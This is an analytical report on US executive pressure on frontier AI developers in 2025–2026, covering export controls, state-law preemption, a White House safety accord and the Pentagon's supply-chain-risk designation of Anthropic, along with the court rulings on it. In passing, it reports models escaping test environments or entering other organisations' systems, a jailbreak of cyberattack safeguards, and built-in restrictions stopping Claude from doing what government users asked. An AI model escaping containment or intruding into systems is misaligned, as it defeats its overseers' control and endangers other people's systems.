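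Data centres involve the largest sums. The day after his inauguration, Trump stood beside OpenAI and its partners as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on computing in the United States, and promised to use emergency powers to help them get electricity. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available. But states, counties and utilities make most of the decisions about power. xAI, for example, needed a permit from the county health department to run gas turbines at its Memphis data centre. The president can therefore probably do more to speed up a project than to stop one.

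The administration can also offer scientific data and computing. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. Under it, the Energy Department is working with companies and universities to build an AI platform from federal datasets and supercomputers. Orrick's *Trump Launches AI "Genesis Mission"* (2025) notes that the order places no obligations on companies but may affect the AI market. A developer that officials left out would lack access that its rivals had.

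### Control over releases

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Sixteen months later, his staff had drafted an order on testing. He called off the signing on 21 May 2026 because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), and signed a revised version on 2 June.

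The order asks developers to let the government examine certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. The White House insisted that the order was not a licensing scheme, but *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative site The Blaze, called it "the regulation that will not say its name". In early August officials reviewed the finished testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026).

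On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which rival models could find without a jailbreak. It also said the US government had helped test the safeguards before the launch.

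The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic had been unable to sell its best products for 18 days, and it had few legal options because Congress has exempted most export decisions from ordinary judicial review. No other government power on this list works as fast or affects as much of a developer's business.

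The evidence that the directive was punishment is fairly thin, although the suspicion is natural because Anthropic was already in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Unlike the order against Paul Weiss, the directive ended after a security review, and there is no public sign that officials demanded anything unrelated in return. A government that takes AI risk seriously would also want some power to stop a model whose safeguards have failed. But officials gave no reasons that an outsider could check, and if Anthropic was right about rival models, they treated it differently from its competitors.

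### State laws and the attempts to override them

California adopted SB 53, the first important state law on frontier AI, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. Developers would therefore gain more from a federal override of state law by avoiding stricter laws in future than by escaping this one.

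The administration's case for overriding state AI laws is that AI is a national industry. If every state writes its own rules, developers will tend to follow the strictest, so legislators in California will in effect govern customers in Texas who never voted for them. Complying with fifty sets of rules is also harder for a small company than for Google. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote in 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as quoted by CGTN. Opponents argue that Congress has not passed its own safety law, so overriding the state laws would leave nothing in their place.

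In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and another attempt in Congress to block such laws failed that autumn. On 11 December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department, the FTC, the FCC and others to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). A president can't repeal a state's law by executive order, so the order relies on lawsuits and money, the method the administration had used on universities. It created a task force to challenge the laws in court, and it threatens states that pass "onerous" ones with the loss of some federal funding (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, 2025). The funds at risk include part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme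 (Potomac Law, *A Major Shift in US AI Governance Is Underway*).

### Officials' accusations against Anthropic

Anthropic had opposed the ten-year ban and endorsed SB 53. On 14 October 2025, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI, Sacks accused the company on X of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting the government to adopt rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals can't. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, and later wrote that the company had consistently positioned itself as a foe of the administration.

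Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had praised much of the administration's AI plan, worked for the Pentagon and given up sales to companies under Chinese control. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements, which is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, at least for that law. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from faked images to hiring software, and one company can't have inspired most of them. But Sacks's general worry was reasonable, because a large developer can gain from safety rules even if it sincerely believes in them.

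The attack does not seem to have harmed Anthropic's business much. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that by September 2026 the company's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A hostile post by an official is more worrying when the official's colleagues control contracts and export licences, because it can suggest what they might do next.

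### What the six companies did

| Company | State laws and federal override | Testing commitments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for a federal override in March 2025; urged California to accept federal or European compliance instead of its own rules | Agreement with federal testers since 2024; signed the EU's code of practice |
| Google | Asked for an override in March 2025 | Signed the EU code; agreement with federal testers in May 2026 |
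| Meta | Funded a California political committee favouring light regulation, then called SB 53 a positive step | Refused the EU code |
| Microsoft | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban, though its chief scientist criticised it | Signed the EU code; agreement with federal testers in May 2026 |
| xAI | Sued California in December 2025 over a law on disclosing training data | Signed only the EU code's safety chapter; agreement with federal testers in May 2026 |
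| Anthropic | Opposed the ten-year ban and endorsed SB 53; drafted a partial override in 2026 | Agreement with federal testers since 2024; signed the EU code |

All six companies except Microsoft also signed the White House accord of September 2026.

OpenAI changed its position the most. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in May 2023 for a federal agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Pressure from Trump explains little of the change, because OpenAI had already opposed a stricter California bill in August 2024, under Biden. Commercial interest is a better explanation. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, and licensing would have burdened its rivals more, but by 2025 it had close competitors in several countries. The new administration did make the later position easier to defend,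 and OpenAI used the White House's argument about competition with China when it asked for a federal override of state laws.

Meta's motives are less clear. It refused to sign the EU's code in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law behind it. Fourteen months later it signed the White House accord, which also calls for outside evaluators. Meta may object only to promises a regulator can enforce, and the accord contains none. Refusing an invitation from the president would also have been riskier for a company whose antitrust case was still on appeal.

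In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not good enough, arguing that a pause by one developer does little if the others continue. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum the same week, but it wanted different contract terms and had no obvious interest in the training promise. Competition is the more likely cause, as the company's own explanation implies.

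It is hard to find a clear case of a large developer giving up a position on safety laws because the administration threatened it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all wanted less state regulation, as Trump did, so he had no need to threaten them. Anthropic, the exception, kept supporting state laws after Sacks's attack, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI regulation. In June it told Congress not to block state rules without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

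### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. On 29 September Trump hosted the AI industry's leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document on safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the document's title is Trump's preferred name for AI.

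*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company would monitor what its models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems without permission. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. An independent committee of the board would receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixed any problems. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

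The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the White House was considering this, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post). The auditors have no deadline for finishing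 their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the companies will write the minimum standards themselves.

It is easier to show that Trump adopted the companies' safety measures than that the companies accommodated him by signing. Every signatory except xAI had made similar promises to Biden in 2023, when the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out a duty to make sure products were safe before release. The EU's code also covers risk assessment and outside evaluation. Trump had dismissed this approach as a burden on industry, but by late 2026 his officials were setting deadlines for it. The summer's incidents probably did more to change his mind than any developer's lobbying.

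But the companies also gave Trump something he wanted, a response to the incidents that didn't require asking Congress for a law. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. In return, the companies could argue that regulation was less urgent. This fits the definition of accommodation only loosely, since no known threat came with the invitation and the accord has no penalty for staying out. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. For developers that already had safety teams and outside testers, signing was an easy way to please the president, but it may also have required real changes from Meta and xAI.

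The accord could become more coercive without any change to its text. The task force's chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and his deputies include Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025. These officials have influence over intelligence work, military contracts and consumer-protection cases. A developer that missed a deadline would have broken no law, but the officials could use that influence against it. They could also overlook the same failure by a company they liked. A statute with published standards would reduce both risks, because a court could check how officials applied it.

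### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Outside evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours.

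Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House of Representatives in July. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes the fullest case against the draft. It set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, so developers could choose the least demanding one. It required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Both bills would override the main state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, and it gave Commerce no power to tighten the rules later. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on security and on AI systems that do AI research.

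Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put some of the company's ideas into legal language at the request of congressional offices and was not everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the thresholds came from California law and conceded that it was probably time to review them. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws, which he called "not precise enough", so that states could still set standards for evaluators. He added that some members of Congress would not pass any bill that left state regulation untouched. He also argued that the power to block models was substantial and needed protection against abuse.

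After June, Anthropic had good reason to worry about government abuse. Hashim thinks the draft is clearly the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a lack of enforcement against everyone. That fear would explain why the draft required a judge's approval, but it explains less convincingly why the draft let evaluators certify themselves. A federal licensing office would give officials another way to pressure developers, but Congress could have an independent body set the standards. Self-certification is better explained by commercial interest, or by Anthropic expecting Congress to accept little.

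The draft might not have prevented another shutdown like the one in June. Cimino said it would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place, and the government had used an export control to shut down Fable 5. Even if the law made it hard to block a model openly in court, the government might still have been able to block one easily by sending a letter.

Anthropic changed its position again after the criticism. In December 2026 Amodei admitted that the company should not have presented its ideas in what looked like a complete bill and that the override was too broad, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). He said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed. He also promised to support mandatory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, and waiting periods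 to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals to Congress had met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

This was stricter than Anthropic's position in June, when it would have accepted an override in return for a strong enough federal law. Amodei says he believed in the stricter version all along, and he may well have. But he stated it after weeks of criticism from safety advocates and a month after voters gave both chambers of Congress to the Democrats. The advocates' opinion matters to Anthropic because it recruits and sells on its reputation for caution. The visible pressure on this question came from people who wanted the company to be stricter.

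## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court rulings on it

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier's product on national security grounds. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented. The Pentagon relied on two laws that send disputes to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue both in California, where it won, and in Washington, where it lost.

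The two courts agreed on most of what happened. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin had also ruled on the University of California's research funding. Court papers call the Pentagon the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.

### The contract and the two restrictions

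Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a $200 million contract. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

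These two usage restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what military users typed into Claude, and it had no technical way to enforce the restrictions on the Pentagon's systems.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, including those with Anthropic's competitors.

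### Two accounts of the failed talks

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, exchanged emails and draft terms from December 2025 to early March 2026. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. He said Anthropic based its limits on these uses on what it knew about its models and was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

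Michael described Anthropic as a supplier that wanted a say in military decisions. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Lin treats this as an offer to be flexible, and it may have been, but a military official would understandably not want to phone a company during an operation.

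Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and wrote that the episode made officials wonder whether Anthropic might one day cause its software to stop working. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and it is undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use.

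Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as indispensable.

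Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The orders of 27 February and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He called the company "RADICAL LEFT" and "WOKE", and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced in a post that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He called the decision final and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to military work.

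The paperwork came afterwards. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, signed a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth made the formal designation the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

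Hegseth based his formal designation on two laws. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, covers purchases for national security systems. The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and Congress let only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under it. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the FASCSA designation there and everything else before Lin in San Francisco.

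### What rivals and cloud companies did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff. After public criticism, it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Elon Musk's xAI had accepted all lawful uses for classified work a few days before Hegseth's post, and Google reportedly signed a classified agreement on similar terms in April.

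OpenAI therefore got written limits on the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. The main difference is that OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and policy, while Anthropic objected that existing law allows too much. The government could accept OpenAI's limits without letting a company forbid lawful uses.

In a memo to staff on 27 February, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said "straight up lies". He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it supported AI regulation, had not supported Trump and had kept to its restrictions. The memo leaked on 4 March. The next day Amodei publicly apologised for its tone, which he said did not reflect his considered views. He offered to keep supplying the military at a nominal price during the transition but did not give up the two restrictions.

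Anthropic's competitors gave it more support than the largest law firms gave Perkins Coie. OpenAI said publicly that the Pentagon should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the terms OpenAI had accepted. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs for Anthropic. The Industry Trade Associations (2026), four groups that represent technology companies, supported Anthropic in Washington, as did former military leaders and 149 former judges. The published opinion lists only one brief on the government's side, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. But OpenAI gave up little by supporting Anthropic, because it had already taken the military work when it objected to the punishment.

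Microsoft, Google and Amazon probably helped Anthropic more. All three sell Claude through their cloud services and hold Pentagon contracts, so Hegseth's post, read literally, required them to choose between the two. Within about a week of the post, all three said they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They followed the formal designation, which covers only products and services for the military, and ignored the broader post. They also had financial reasons to do so, since Google and Amazon were investors in Anthropic and Microsoft had promised to invest. The Pentagon can hardly do without these three companies, its largest cloud suppliers. A contractor that depends on the Pentagon for most of its revenue would have found it much harder to ignore the defence secretary.

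### The claimed losses

Anthropic told Lin that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military.

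The government answered that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures on 26 March, so the growth showed only how the company did without them. Her reasoning holds for those measures but not for the FASCSA designation, which she could not suspend and which stayed in force while Anthropic grew. The exclusion from military work alone has evidently not crippled the company, and the main danger came from the wider measures.

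### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August 2026, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on every claim but one. She rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had barely developed it. She also ruled for several agencies that had done nothing or taken only temporary steps.

On the retaliation claim, the judge first rejected the government's argument that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Anthropic had argued publicly about how far the government should use AI for surveillance and war, which is a matter of public concern even if a contract prompted the argument. She relied partly on the Supreme Court's ruling for the National Rifle Association in a case where New York's regulator had also targeted business relationships.

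Lin cited the government's own statements as evidence of its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had risen because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin disagreed because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years without recording any supply chain concerns, and had raised one only after the dispute became public.

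Another of Lin's reasons is weaker. The government told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company the designation. But Hegseth's ultimatum had threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused, and Michael was still trying to close a deal on 4 March. Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by signing.

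She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She read this as describing hidden attacks rather than open disagreement over contract terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the company showed that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, although the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

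The Pentagon had also broken the law's procedural rules. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters to the congressional committees mentioned none. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. The Pentagon's regulations also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had done it himself. Lin also held that the government had violated due process by labeling Anthropic a danger to the country without first telling it why and giving it a chance to respond.

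Her order annuls the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's instruction to contractors. The government had conceded that no law authorised that instruction. The order also bars agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, but it leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict. That conflict, the war with Iran, had begun the day after Trump's post. At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg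 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

FASCSA's definition is broader than the one Lin applied. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it in order to, among other things, "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" something, and "deny" to mean to "decline to grant or allow" it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA is one of the trade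 groups that had supported Anthropic.)

Under these definitions, Anthropic controls how the product operates because it trains Claude to behave in certain ways. It uses that control partly to stop Claude from doing things the company opposes, so it declines to allow some functions the Pentagon wants. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what a company does, not why.

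In response to the evidence that Anthropic has no kill switch, the court said that the company reshapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models "trapped in amber". The court also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One known example was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice in it, though malice was irrelevant under the majority's definition.

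In her dissent, Henderson interpreted "otherwise manipulate" by looking at the terms listed before it. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" both describe deliberate subversion, so she read "otherwise manipulate" as covering deceptive acts of the same kind, rather than a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. Kevin Frazier similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the court relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to different threats.

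The text gives the majority's reading some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs and replaced the older law's "adversary" with "any person". But the reading would also cover a satellite company that refuses to sell images of certain places, or a software company that limits how many people may use its program, since each controls a product and declines to allow some functions. If such companies are supply chain risks whenever the Pentagon dislikes their terms, only officials' restraint keeps the law from applying to most technology suppliers. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That would include OpenAI if it ever enforced its own limits against the Pentagon's wishes.

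Much of the majority's remaining reasoning rested on deference to the government. The majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly restricted model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail. Anthropic sees an opposite danger, that an unreliable model might kill the wrong people. The court said weighing such risks is the job of the president and the defence secretary. It accepted a "clean break" with Anthropic because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

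The court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The sequence of events supports this finding. Anthropic had campaigned for regulation for years while the Pentagon gave it clearances and contracts, and Hegseth's threat depended on the contract term. The court's reasoning is less convincing for Anthropic's public statements about the negotiations, since Michael's memo listed those among the reasons for calling the company a risk.

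| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The FASCSA designation only |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What creates the risk | Covert sabotage or subversion | Control that denies a function, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
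| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process; not harmless | Lawful because of urgency; any legal error harmless |
| Milder measures | The Pentagon did not properly consider them | The Pentagon could choose a clean break |

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because the two statutes use different definitions. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about the motive behind designations that Hegseth made on the same day.

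They also disagreed about notice. The Pentagon had skipped FASCSA's advance notice by claiming urgency, then sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March and rejected the company's objections on 3 June. The majority reasoned that since the objections had failed, hearing them earlier would have made no difference. This reasoning assumes the Pentagon considered them with an open mind, although Hegseth had called the decision final in February. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August 2026 ruling about the Pentagon's listing of Hesai as a "Chinese military company". That ruling required the government to give such a company notice and a chance to respond before listing it, unless the government could show a specific need for haste.

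### Where the comparison with the law firms held

Lawyers from WilmerHale, one of the four firms that had won rulings against Trump's executive orders, signed Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the Washington case. The retaliation claim they made for Anthropic has the same elements as the one that had succeeded for their own firm. Lin's reasoning follows much the same steps as the law-firm rulings, though her order does not cite them.

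The two disputes were most alike in their public orders. In both, officials put their hostility in writing and tried to put pressure on the target through companies with federal contracts. Hegseth's instruction was broader than the order against Perkins Coie, which required contractors to disclose their dealings with the firm and threatened the contracts involved.

As with the law firms, the government's dealings with Anthropic also weakened its claim of a security risk. Judge Howell had doubted that Paul Weiss's lawyers were ever a danger, because Trump withdrew his order in return for free legal work. Lin doubted that Anthropic was a saboteur, because Michael was still negotiating with it after signing his memo. In April, White House officials also discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The parallel is imperfect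 because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change the very terms that the Pentagon said made Claude risky, whereas free legal work has nothing to do with protecting secrets.

The comparison with the law firms failed in the D.C. Circuit on the question of causation. Trump's grievances against the firms concerned their clients, their lawsuits and the lawyers they had hired, and none of them had refused to sell something to the government on the government's terms. Anthropic had refused, which gave the government a lawful explanation that the judges could accept. Under the rule for contractors, from the case of the Kansas rubbish hauler, the government wins if it would have done the same thing regardless of the contractor's speech. Lin thought that rule didn't apply, because barring a company from dealing with its other customers goes far beyond ending a contract. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing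 only Anthropic's exclusion from military systems, where the Pentagon looks much more like an ordinary customer.

The government could also rely on a statute that lets the Pentagon exclude risky products, whereas Trump had ordered agencies to shun Perkins Coie largely on his own authority. Because the majority read that statute broadly, Anthropic needed strong proof of a forbidden motive, and the contract dispute made such a motive hard to prove.

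The two rulings together fit the facts better than either does alone. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, and perhaps why it would keep Claude out of its contractors' military systems. The refusal does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes army boots should have to cancel its accounting department's subscription.

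The law-firm appeal is pending in the same court, so the government may now cite the September ruling there. The ruling's deference on national security could help the government defend its suspension of the firms' clearances. It is less useful for defending the rest of the orders, which do not punish the firms for refusing a contract term.

### What remains in force

Claude is still excluded from the Pentagon's systems, whether Anthropic or another contractor supplies it. Lin's order blocks the wider measures, so civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may buy it for non-military work.

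In practice, some companies may avoid Claude altogether. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only in its own offices is probably within the law, but it has to keep that use separate from its military projects and be able to prove that separation. Switching to a competitor may be cheaper, and an injunction cannot stop companies from doing so, as Perkins Coie found.

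By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Claude to other systems, according to its chief technology officer, who expected to finish that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that the military depends on. That rule addresses the risk of a supplier interfering with its model more directly than the designation does, and it applies to Anthropic's competitors too. It weakens the argument that the designation is necessary, although a commander might reasonably prefer not to depend on suppliers obeying the rule.

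Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's military business, because both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Anthropic would regain the right to compete for contracts and lose a damaging label. The ruling would not affect the government's other pressure on the company, such as the export order that shut down two of its models in June, because that pressure rests on different laws.

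### The request for a rehearing

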